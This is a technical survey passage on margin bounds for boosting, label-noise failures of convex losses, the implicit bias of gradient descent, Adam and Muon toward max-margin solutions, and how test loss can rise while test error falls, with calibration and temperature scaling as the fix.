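Later bounds used quantities other than the smallest margin, which a single odd example can determine. In 2011, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a bound sharper than Breiman's, based on what they called the equilibrium margin, or Emargin. On benchmark data, AdaBoost usually had a larger Emargin and a smaller test error than LP-AdaBoost, a variant that adjusts the votes to maximise the smallest margin.

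Gao and Zhou joined the 1998 bound to Breiman's in 2013. Let s be the share of training margins at most θ, and let K = log n · log|H| / (θ²n). Leaving out constants and the term for δ, the three bounds are:

| Bound | Form | Value if K = 0.01 and s = 0 | Value if K = 0.01 and s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | s + √K | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Breiman | K, only if s = 0 | 0.01 | does not apply |
| Gao and Zhou | s + √(sK) + K | 0.01 | 0.08 |

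So a few small margins do little harm, provided that the rest are large.

*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) gave the first lower bounds. For a wide range of n, θ, s and sizes of H, it constructed data on which some vote has at most a share s of its margins below θ but a test error close to Gao and Zhou's upper bound. A gap of √(log n) remained between the two bounds in the middle term. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) closed it with a better upper bound, in which log(e/s) replaces log n in that term. For finite sets of base classifiers, bounds that use only these quantities can now hardly be improved.

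For infinite sets, *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) gives a bound within a small factor of the known lower limit. Høgsgaard then removed that factor for votes whose training margins are all large. AdaBoost's worst-case error is therefore of order d log(nγ²/d)/(nγ²), plus log(1/δ)/n. The best possible boosting method avoids the factor log(nγ²/d), so AdaBoost is not optimal even though it guarantees large margins. Høgsgaard and Larsen proved that a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on its own independent sample, achieves the optimal order on average.

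These lower bounds concern worst-case data, and real data may be much easier. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, by Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), shows that Gao and Zhou's bound does not explain the performance of modern gradient boosters, which are successors of AdaBoost, and gives a more refined margin bound that does. Margins thus remain part of the best available explanation, but that explanation needs more than the share of examples whose margins fall below a single threshold.

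### Wrong labels

The exponential loss handles wrong training labels badly. If each base classifier has a weighted error of 0.3, then in every round the weight of a misclassified example grows by a factor of 7/3 relative to that of a correctly classified one. If one example is misclassified in ten rounds and another is classified correctly in all ten, their relative weight changes by a factor of about 4,800. An example with a wrong label is likely to be misclassified repeatedly, so AdaBoost concentrates on fitting it.

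*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) measured how much label noise harms AdaBoost by randomly changing a fixed share of the labels in nine data sets. The table shows the number of data sets on which AdaBoost was significantly better or worse than each alternative; the rest were ties.

| Labels changed | Against a single tree | Against bagging |
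|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse | 5 better, 0 worse |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse | 1 better, 5 worse |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse | 1 better, 6 worse |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse | 0 better, 6 worse |

Dietterich warned that the main statistical test gives too many false positives, but the reversal against bagging is too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason. The test labels were also noisy, which raised every method's measured error.

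Long and Servedio proved that replacing the exponential loss with the logistic loss, whose slope is never steeper than −1, is not enough to solve the problem. Their theorem covers every convex loss that never increases with the margin, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and tends to zero for large margins. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and ½, they construct four examples that some vote classifies perfectly. Minimising the loss on these examples under random label noise gives a vote that misclassifies two of them.

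There are two base classifiers, which simply output the coordinates x_1 and x_2 of the input. All four true labels are +1. One example is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), for a small positive γ that depends on the loss and the noise rate. A vote for x_1 alone gets all four right. Now take γ = 0.01 and flip each label with probability 0.1. Minimising the expected loss gives these votes:

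| Loss | Weight on x_1 | Weight on x_2 | Raw margin of the two examples at (γ, −γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.3 | 18.8 | −0.16 |
| Exponential | 1.1 | 10.4 | −0.09 |
| Hinge | 1.0 | 19.8 | −0.19 |

Because of the flipped copies of (1, 0), a large weight on x_1 gives a high loss. With a small weight on x_1, the other three examples have margins near zero, and increasing these margins lowers the loss. Weight on x_2 raises the margin at (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers the margin of each example at (γ, −γ), so the minimiser misclassifies those two. The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a corner, but the hinge loss fails on the same data.

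Stopping early does not help, whatever the number of rounds, and neither does limiting the L1 norm of the voting weights if the limit is fixed before seeing the data. The theorem leaves open whether a limit adapted to the data could work, and whether boosting can tolerate noise at rates low enough relative to γ. It does not apply to non-convex losses. Long and Servedio also point to boosting algorithms of a different design that provably tolerate this kind of noise.

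The proof uses base classifiers with real-valued outputs. For base classifiers that output only ±1, Long and Servedio ran an experiment on 100 artificial data sets with 10% label noise. Before the noise was added, an equal vote of the 21 features classified every example correctly. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss is linear for negative margins. The two losses that grow more slowly than the exponential loss at negative margins reduced the harm from label noise but did not remove it.

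Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear model instead of the loss or the algorithm. The four examples support this, because a model that could choose its output separately for each input would minimise the logistic loss by outputting log 9 everywhere, and would classify all four correctly.

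In Long and Servedio's noisy distribution, every input appears with both labels, so no classifier can fit it completely. Their theorem therefore does not cover a large network that fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones.

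## Logistic regression trained long after it fits the data

AdaBoost lowers the exponential loss by changing one voting weight per round, whereas gradient descent changes every weight at every step. For linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on separable data, Soudry and colleagues worked out which direction the weights converge in and how fast. Their theorem explains how the test loss can rise without limit while the classifier's predictions hardly change.

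### The theorem

The classifier is a linear rule without a constant offset, f(x) = w·x, and some choice of w classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent runs with a constant, small enough step on a smooth loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = w* log t + r(t).

Here w* is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, so it points in the max-margin direction. The remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost every data set, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The starting weights and the step size affect only the remainder.

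The exponential loss gives the same result if the step size is less than 1 divided by the starting loss. Cross-entropy also gives it for almost every data set, with a multi-class version of w*. The theorem covers a constant offset if the offset is the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. In the limit, the offset then counts as part of the length of the weight vector, unlike in the standard support vector machine.

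### Why the weights turn towards the max-margin direction

Let z_i be the input of example i times its label, so that its margin under weights w is w·z_i, and let v be any weight vector that separates the data. The slope of the total loss in the direction v is the sum, over all examples, of the loss's slope at w·z_i times v·z_i. Since the loss's slope is always negative and v·z_i is always positive, the sum is never zero, and no finite w can be a minimum. But gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero, which can happen only if every margin, and therefore the weights, grow without limit.

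As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. Under the exponential loss, each step adds a multiple of the sum of e^(−m_i) z_i to w, and the logistic loss does nearly the same once margins are large. Two examples with margins 1 and 1.5 have coefficients 0.37 and 0.22 in this sum. If w becomes ten times larger, the margins become 10 and 15, and the second example's coefficient is less than 1% of the first's. In the limit, only the examples that tie for the smallest margin, the support vectors, still influence the weights. The limiting direction is then a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for the max-margin problem.

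The same exponential makes the smallest margin m grow logarithmically. Its growth rate is proportional to e^(−m), so m equals log t plus a constant, where t is training time.

An example small enough to solve by hand shows all of this. The data are nine copies of a positive example at (1, 1) and one negative example at (−1, 1). The max-margin solution is w* = (1, 0), which gives all ten examples a margin of 1. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and takes tiny steps on the total exponential loss, and t is the number of steps times the step size. Because the two inputs are at right angles, their margins grow independently, as log(1 + 18t) for the nine copies and log(1 + 2t) for the single example.

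| t | Total training loss | Smallest margin | Smallest normalised margin (best possible: 1) | Angle from w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 0.49 | 24.5° |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.82 | 9.7° |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 | 0.90 | 5.7° |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 14.5 | 0.93 | 4.0° |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 28.3 | 0.96 | 2.1° |

The nine copies shift w towards them until its second coordinate settles at log 3, about 1.1. After that, the angle shrinks only because the first coordinate keeps growing like log t, so halving the angle requires squaring t.

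In general, the training loss falls as 1/t, while the gap between the smallest normalised margin and the best possible one closes only as 1/log t. A classifier can therefore have a training loss of one in a million and still be some way from its limit. Soudry and colleagues give this as a reason why further training can help even when the loss is already tiny.

But most of the turning happens early. The angle in the example starts at 39° and is below 10° by t = 100. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) studied this phase for the exponential and logistic losses with small steps, and proved that, for fixed data, w loosely aligns with the max-margin direction on a different and shorter time scale than the 1/log t formula suggests. The guarantee is weak. If γ is the best possible smallest normalised margin, for inputs of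 length at most 1, the guaranteed cosine between w and w* is about γ, or √γ on favourable data. For γ = 0.1, even √γ allows an angle of 72°. The explicit time bound is also doubly exponential in a quantity of order 1/γ³ or larger, which is far longer than any real run at that margin. In Bao's simulations, the direction of w settles long before its length does, which is more convincing evidence for quick early alignment than the bound.

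### What happens to the test loss

A rule that classifies the whole training set correctly will usually get some new inputs wrong. Suppose w* gives a test point a margin of −a. Leaving out the remainder, the point's margin after t steps is −a log t, and its loss is:

- logistic: log(1 + e^(a log t)) = log(1 + t^a), which is close to a log t
- exponential: e^(a log t) = t^a

A bounded remainder changes the logistic loss on a misclassified test point by at most a constant, and the exponential loss by at most a constant factor. If w* classifies a test point correctly with margin b, both losses on it are about t^(−b), which tends to zero. Misclassified points therefore eventually account for almost all of the test loss.

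With a = 0.5, increasing training from 100 steps to a million raises the logistic loss on the misclassified point from 2.4 to 6.9 and the exponential loss from 10 to 1,000. But the weights converge to the same direction whichever loss is used for training, so in the limit the predictions and test error are also the same.

If w* misclassifies even one example in a validation set (held-out data for monitoring training), the logistic loss on that set grows at least as fast as log t. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

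The advice is sound, but the theorem guarantees only that the smallest training margin approaches its maximum, not that the error will fall. Margin bounds give some reason to expect better predictions from a larger margin, and Soudry and colleagues do expect them for many data sets. On a particular data set, though, the max-margin direction can predict worse than a direction reached earlier in training.

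The test error mostly determines how soon the rise in test loss matters. After many steps, the mean logistic loss is roughly the share of misclassified test points times their average a times log t. A classifier that always outputs zero has a mean loss of 0.69. If the trained classifier misclassifies 10% of test points and their a averages 0.5, its mean loss reaches that level after about a million steps. If it misclassifies only 1%, with the same average a, this takes about 10⁶⁰ steps.

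In *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, Schliserman and Koren (2022) proved a bound that is consistent with this arithmetic. They assume that one linear rule classifies the whole population correctly, with a normalised margin of at least γ. After T steps on n training examples, the expected logistic loss on new data is then at most of order log²T/(γ²T) + log²T/(γ²n). Apart from logarithmic factors, this is as good as the known bounds on classification error. The test loss stays low unless T is exponentially large, so few people train on such data long enough to see the logarithmic rise. However, the assumption rules out label noise, and with noisy labels the 10% case is the more realistic of the two.

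### The hinge loss, weight decay and heavier tails

None of this applies to the hinge loss, because the weights, and therefore the test loss, stop changing once every training margin reaches 1. The weights may not stop in the max-margin direction. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the hinge loss typically ends at a finite solution that depends on the starting point. In the ten-example problem, starting from zero happens to lead to w* = (1, 0), because the inputs are at right angles to each other. Starting from (3, 1) gives margins of 4 and 2, so the loss is already zero and the weights never move, although they point 18° away from w*.

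A little weight decay changes this by adding λ times the squared length of w to the training loss. In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved that as λ shrinks to zero, the direction of the minimiser of this sum tends to the max-margin direction under the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. For the hinge loss, this happens because many weight vectors have zero loss and the penalty selects the shortest of them, which is w* by definition.

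The solutions share a direction but differ greatly in scale. As λ approaches 0, the smallest margin of the hinge solution approaches exactly 1. The smallest margins of the logistic and exponential solutions grow without bound, roughly as log(1/λ), so a tiny penalty acts much like a long training run. If w* misclassifies a test point with margin −a, the hinge loss on that point tends to 1 + a, while the logistic loss keeps growing as λ falls. With the hinge loss, vanishing weight decay therefore gives the max-margin classifier without an ever-growing test loss.

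The penalty also determines which margin is maximised. If it sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, the limiting classifier maximises the margin normalised by the L1 norm, as in boosting theory. *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004) shows that boosting approximately minimises its loss under a bound on the L1 norm, and that further rounds relax this bound. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Descent Follows the Regularization Path for General Losses*, similarly note that gradient descent and squared weight decay both lead to the L2 max-margin classifier.

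The exponential tail is important here. Rosset and colleagues' condition is that a slightly smaller margin must eventually cost vastly more: the ratio of the loss at (1 − ε)m to the loss at m has to go to infinity for every ε > 0. For e^(−m) the ratio is e^(εm), which does. For a loss that falls as 1/m it is 1/(1 − ε) however large m becomes. (The hinge loss meets the condition at m = 1, where the loss is zero and any smaller margin costs something.)

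Nacson and colleagues found that nearly the same distinction holds for gradient descent without a penalty. Under mild technical conditions, losses whose tails fall faster than any inverse power of the margin m lead to the max-margin direction, but losses with polynomial tails in general do not. With a tail of 1/m, an example with twice the smallest margin has a quarter of a support vector's influence on the gradient, however large the weights grow, so it continues to affect the direction.

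A heavier tail also makes the outputs grow faster. If the loss falls as m^(−k) in the margin m, a single margin grows as t^(1/(k+2)) rather than log t, which is a cube root for k = 1. If such a loss is linear at negative margins, the loss on misclassified test points grows at the same rate. Accordingly, Schliserman and Koren's guarantee for polynomial tails gets worse when training goes on too long.

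Lighter tails do not help either. With a tail like e^(−m²), margins grow only as the square root of log t, and the guaranteed rate at which the margin gap closes slows correspondingly. Among the tails that Nacson and colleagues analysed, the exponential tail gives the fastest convergence to the max-margin direction, but only at a rate of 1/log t with a fixed step size.

### Larger steps

The theorem assumes steps small enough for the loss to fall at every step. People usually train networks with larger steps, and the training loss fluctuates as it decreases. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved that for linear logistic regression with any constant step size, and under a mild condition on the support vectors, the loss still falls as 1/t in the long run and the weights still turn towards w*.

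With large steps, gradient descent on the exponential loss can diverge. If a step moves an example to a margin of −10, the slope there has a magnitude of about 1 for the logistic loss and 22,026 for the exponential loss, so the next step overshoots by far more with the exponential loss. This is a practical reason to prefer the logistic loss, but it does not follow from the original theorem, because the two losses have the same limit when the steps are small.

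Gradient descent can also be much faster with large steps. With small steps, it needs about 1/ε steps to reach a training loss of ε. In 2024 Wu and coauthors cut this to about 1/√ε by using a step size of about 1/√ε. The loss oscillates at first, then falls steadily. Their estimate of how long the oscillation lasts grew in proportion to the step size, which limited the speed they could prove. Crawshaw and Liu showed in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) that, for two-dimensional data and large enough steps, the number of steps before the oscillation ends depends on the data but not on the step size.

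*Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) extended the improvement to any dimension. With a step size of 1/ε, gradient descent needs on the order of (log(1/ε))^p steps to reach a loss of ε, where p depends on the margin and on the number of dimensions that the data span. In two dimensions p is zero, but for a margin of 0.1 and data that span many dimensions it is more than 200, and the new bound is then better than the old one only at losses far too small to matter.

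These results concern the training loss, but the faster descent increases the loss on misclassified test points. Starting from zero, with inputs of length at most 1 and the mean logistic loss, the first step moves the weights at least half the step size times γ in the direction of w*, and later steps never reduce their component in that direction. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the target loss is 10⁻⁶. A step size of 10⁶ gives weights of length at least 50,000, whereas small steps would reach a similar loss with a length of about 140. If the two runs end in the same direction, a test point that both misclassify has a loss several hundred times larger after the fast run.

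Other schemes let the step grow as the loss falls. Nacson and colleagues divided each step by the size of the gradient and proved that, under the exponential loss, the margin gap shrinks as log t/√t. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) gives a schedule of growing steps under which the loss falls exponentially without oscillating. Large steps still help with weight decay, which gives the loss a finite minimum. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) uses them to reduce the number of steps from about κ to about √κ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest.

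### Adam and Muon

Most large networks are trained with methods other than plain gradient descent, and the choice of method can change which margin grows. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, momentum, which averages recent gradients, made no visible difference to the limit, but Adam did. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size plus a small stability constant, so all the weights move at similar speeds. After two million passes through a small data set, its solution still differed from the L2 max-margin one.

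Theorists first reached conflicting answers about which classifier Adam converges to. Without the small stability constant in the denominator of its update, Adam maximises the max-norm margin, which is the margin divided by the largest absolute weight. With the constant, it converges to the same L2 max-margin classifier as gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) showed that a single run can approach the first solution and then the second. While the gradients are large compared with the constant, Adam's updates depend mostly on their signs, and the classifier approaches the max-norm solution. Once the gradients are far smaller than the constant, the denominator barely changes, so Adam behaves like gradient descent.

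The second phase is extremely slow. Its length depends on the stability constant c, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in the software library PyTorch. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the updates become close to those of gradient descent after on the order of log²(1/c) steps, but the classifier gets close to the L2 solution only after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/c. In experiments on eight artificial data sets with c = 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained when the updates were already close to those of gradient descent. The classifier people use in practice may therefore differ greatly from the theoretical limit. Fan and Szepesvári add that the late drift can improve or worsen predictions on new data.

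In the first phase, the smallest margin under Adam grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes, which is √t for this schedule. Adam therefore increases the outputs and the loss on misclassified test points faster than gradient descent, under which they grow as log t.

The solution Adam reaches also depends on how many examples it uses per step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam without the constant reaches the L2 solution if it uses one example per step. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that, for models with several layers, the step-size schedule can determine whether Adam maximises any fixed kind of margin.

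Muon, a newer method popular for language models, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. In its ideal form, it replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but all singular values equal to 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) analyses this ideal form, which maximises the margin normalised by the largest singular value of the weight matrix. In practice, Muon approximates the replacement using five rounds of a polynomial formula and a small stability constant. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that with these approximations Muon instead reaches the L2 max-margin solution, because the whole formula reduces to multiplication by a constant when gradients are very small.

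As with Adam, their theorem describes the limit of long training. It also requires a step size far smaller than anyone uses, below about 10⁻⁹ for the logistic loss at the default settings, with inputs of length at most 1 and no momentum. The theorem shows that the ideal theory need not describe the real algorithm, but it does not establish which margin Muon favours in an ordinary run.

The training method thus affects the direction of the weights and how quickly they grow. But when the loss has an exponential tail, any method that drives the training loss to zero must make the outputs grow without limit.

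### A convolutional network on CIFAR-10

To see whether a real network behaves the same way, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained it for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with cross-entropy loss, momentum, random batches, a constant step size and no weight decay.

| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
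|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

From epoch 50 to epoch 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a clearly worse classifier. The misclassified pictures can account for the rise in loss. If all the validation loss came from them, their average loss would have risen from about 4 to about 13.

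The table is much weaker evidence that training helps after the network has fitted its data. Validation error was already 9.1% at epoch 400, when training error was 0.07%. It fell by another 0.2 percentage points over the next 3,600 epochs, which is 20 images if the validation set was CIFAR-10's usual 10,000 test images. In a single run, a difference that small could easily be chance, especially as the error had risen by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200. Nearly all the improvement came while the network was still fitting the last of its training data, a stage that the theorem about w* does not describe.

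The network also doesn't follow the linear rates closely. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell by a factor of about 67, whereas a 1/t rate would give a factor of 10. The theorem applies exactly to a network only in special cases, for example if the features that feed its last layer stop changing and separate the classes. Here all the layers kept training, and growth in each layer multiplies the outputs.

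## Widening a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy

Like longer training, extra weights can raise a network's test loss without raising its test error. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Theory of Deep Learning III* with a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and turns each filter's responses into one channel of the next layer.

Their network had five layers, with the same number of channels in every hidden layer. They trained it with cross-entropy at a range of widths, for 70 epochs each, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch, here of 100 images. They used no data augmentation (adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images) and no weight decay, so no explicit penalty kept the outputs small. They kept batch normalisation,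 which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread.

With 16 channels per layer, the network has about 10,000 weights. The number of weights between two layers grows with the square of the number of channels, so the total passes 50,000, or one weight per training picture, at roughly 36 channels. Belkin and colleagues' rule of one parameter per example per class would put the fitting threshold at ten times as many weights. But in a variant of the network with polynomials in place of the ReLUs, the training error was already zero with as many weights as pictures.

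As the network grew large enough to fit its data, the test cross-entropy clearly rose, but the test error did not change. The test error also stayed flat for the polynomial variant, so the effect does not depend on ReLUs.

The fixed training time probably explains part of the rise in test loss. A wider network fits its training images sooner, and the remaining epochs mostly enlarge its outputs, which increases the loss on misclassified test images.

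### The argument from linear models

Poggio and colleagues explain the flat error by extending the max-margin theory of linear classifiers to deep networks. In that theory, the test loss can rise while the error stays low, at least if the classes are well separated. They argue that a deep network follows the same dynamics when it is close to a minimum with zero training error.

An overparameterised network can change its weights in many directions without changing how well it fits the training data. The loss near such a minimum is therefore flat in those directions and curves like a parabola in the others, so gradient descent there follows linear equations.

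To test this picture, they trained a similar five-layer network for about 1,800 epochs, until its training error was zero. Every 100 epochs after that, they added random noise to each layer's weights, with a standard deviation one quarter that of the weights. Each time, further training brought the training loss back to its old level, but the weights grew and the test loss climbed. So the valley floor contains networks that fit the training data equally well but have quite different test losses.

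This supports the picture of a valley, but not the inference from it about margins. The formal proposition assumes a minimum at finite weights and the square loss, which is the squared difference between output and label. Under cross-entropy, the valley floor slopes gently down towards infinite weights. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge the slope and treat cross-entropy by analogy. The Hartman–Grobman theorem, the standard tool for replacing a nonlinear system with a linear one, also doesn't apply to a flat floor, because it needs curvature in every direction. In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) avoid both problems by adding a little weight decay and letting it shrink to zero.

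Even with this repair, the theorem is too weak for the purpose. It guarantees only a continuous change of coordinates that maps the paths of one system onto those of the other. This change need not preserve lengths or angles, and the normalised margin depends on both. For example, any two linear systems that settle to a point are equivalent in this sense if they have the same number of dimensions. The linear approximation also differs from one width to the next, so a max-margin result for each network separately would not explain why a wide network and a narrower one have the same test error.

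### Which test examples carry the rising loss

A rise in the mean test loss could come from many examples getting slightly worse or from a few getting much worse. Borderline cases, which the network still gets right but with less certainty, can account for only a limited rise, although people often blame them. With ten classes, the loss on a correctly classified example is at most log 10, or about 2.3, because the predicted class must have at least a tenth of the probability.

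Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, examined the examples individually. They first trained 95 fully connected networks, each with a hidden layer of 7 to 2,000 units, on 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST until each network had fitted every training example. In the narrowest networks, validation accuracy fell after validation loss reached its minimum, as the older view of overfitting predicts. In the wider ones, validation loss and accuracy tended to rise together, even before the network had fitted all its data. This pattern of rising loss and accuracy also appeared among 80 more networks with 1, 3 or 10 hidden layers, some of them trained on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures. The loss tended to rise much more on the clothing than on the digits.

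They then chose four networks, each with three hidden layers of 100 units, and recorded the loss on every example throughout training. The loss fell on the vast majority of validation examples and grew very large on a small minority. Losses also rose for a while on some training examples but fell again as the network fitted them, whereas the large validation losses did not come back down.

Venter and colleagues checked whether the same validation examples had the extreme losses throughout training. They counted the epochs in which each example was an outlier, meaning that its loss exceeded Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the validation losses. Most examples were never outliers, and those with the largest losses at the end had been outliers for most of training, so the same examples kept getting worse.

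This criterion becomes very easy to meet late in training. If Q1 is near zero and Q3 is 0.01, any loss above 0.025 counts as an outlier, so the final losses are better evidence than the outlier counts. The analysis also does not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, but *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* did, and found that the whole late rise in loss came from misclassified examples.

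Some weights grew at the same points in training as the extreme losses, and kept growing after most training losses were small. Venter and colleagues suggest the cause was that the networks enlarged particular weights to fit unusual training examples. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not test it by limiting the size of those weights.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

A cross-entropy of 10 on an example means the network gives the true class a probability of about one in 22,000. A network with many such losses is overconfident, so its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

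The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts test examples into bins by the network's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of examples in each bin. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins to measure it on CIFAR-100 for ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers. In one series they fixed the depth at 14 layers and varied the number of filters per layer, and in the other they used 64 filters per layer and varied the depth. In both, the calibration error grew substantially with network size.

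Increasing weight decay reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer ResNet, even well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalisation made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that size causes overconfidence, but the width experiment is consistent with their proposed mechanism, in which a network grows more confident after it has fitted its training data.

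Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's overconfidence by dividing all its logits by one number T, the temperature, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction without changing the predicted class.

Suppose a network sorts 100 test pictures into three classes. On the 80 clear pictures, it outputs 8 for the predicted class and 0 for the other two, and it is right 95% of the time. On the 20 blurred pictures, it outputs 4 for the predicted class and 0 for the other two, and it is right 60% of the time. The best temperature is about 2.4.

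| | 80 clear pictures | 20 blurred pictures | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, before and after scaling | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Confidence before scaling | 99.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Confidence after dividing by 2.4 | 93.3% | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| Mean cross-entropy before scaling | 0.40 | 1.64 | 0.65 |
| Mean cross-entropy after dividing by 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

Because scaling divides by the same number for both groups, it leaves the network slightly underconfident on the clear pictures and still overconfident on the blurred ones. But the mean loss would be 0.38 even if confidence matched accuracy in both groups, so scaling removes nearly all the avoidable loss.

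Real networks behave much like this. The table compares two of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested. LeNet is a small, older design with 5 layers, and the ResNet has 110.

| Data | Network | Test error | Calibration error before → after scaling | Test cross-entropy before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 15.57% | 3.02% → 0.93% | 0.469 → 0.459 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 6.21% | 4.60% → 0.83% | 0.329 → 0.210 |
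| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.92% | 4.85% → 2.02% | 1.664 → 1.656 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 27.83% | 16.53% → 1.26% | 1.498 → 1.044 |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet makes 38% fewer errors than LeNet, but its cross-entropy is only 10% lower before scaling and 37% lower after. Comparing the two by raw test loss would therefore miss most of the improvement.

More flexible corrections did no better. When Guo and colleagues gave each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. A full matrix that mixes the outputs of different classes overfitted the held-out data and raised the ResNet's test error on CIFAR-100 to 38.77%.

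Recalibration can also help in choosing when to stop training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the test loss into calibration error, which recalibration can remove, and refinement error, which it cannot. The two are generally lowest at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimises neither. Fitting a temperature after every epoch and stopping when the rescaled validation loss is lowest gave a lower final test loss for several kinds of network and data.

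Temperature scaling can also make the loss depend less on model size. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) studied a logistic classifier on nonlinear features and found that its calibration error peaked near the fitting threshold, but temperature scaling removed the peak.

### Are current networks still overconfident?

Many image classifiers are no longer overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older design, the Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 1.6% by making the network more confident.

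These networks had extensive pretraining on other data and strong regularisation, which discourages a close fit to the training set. Poggio and colleagues had deliberately left out both. So a large network need not be overconfident, although the comparison does not show which part of the newer training method prevents overconfidence. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites an analysis by Bai and colleagues which shows that overparameterisation is not the only cause of overconfidence. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, concludes that modern networks, even without correction, are often better calibrated than the older ones that prompted much of this research.

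Language models can still be badly overconfident, as were all the general-purpose models that *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested as content moderators. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions, so the models missed as much harmful content and raised as many false alarms as before.

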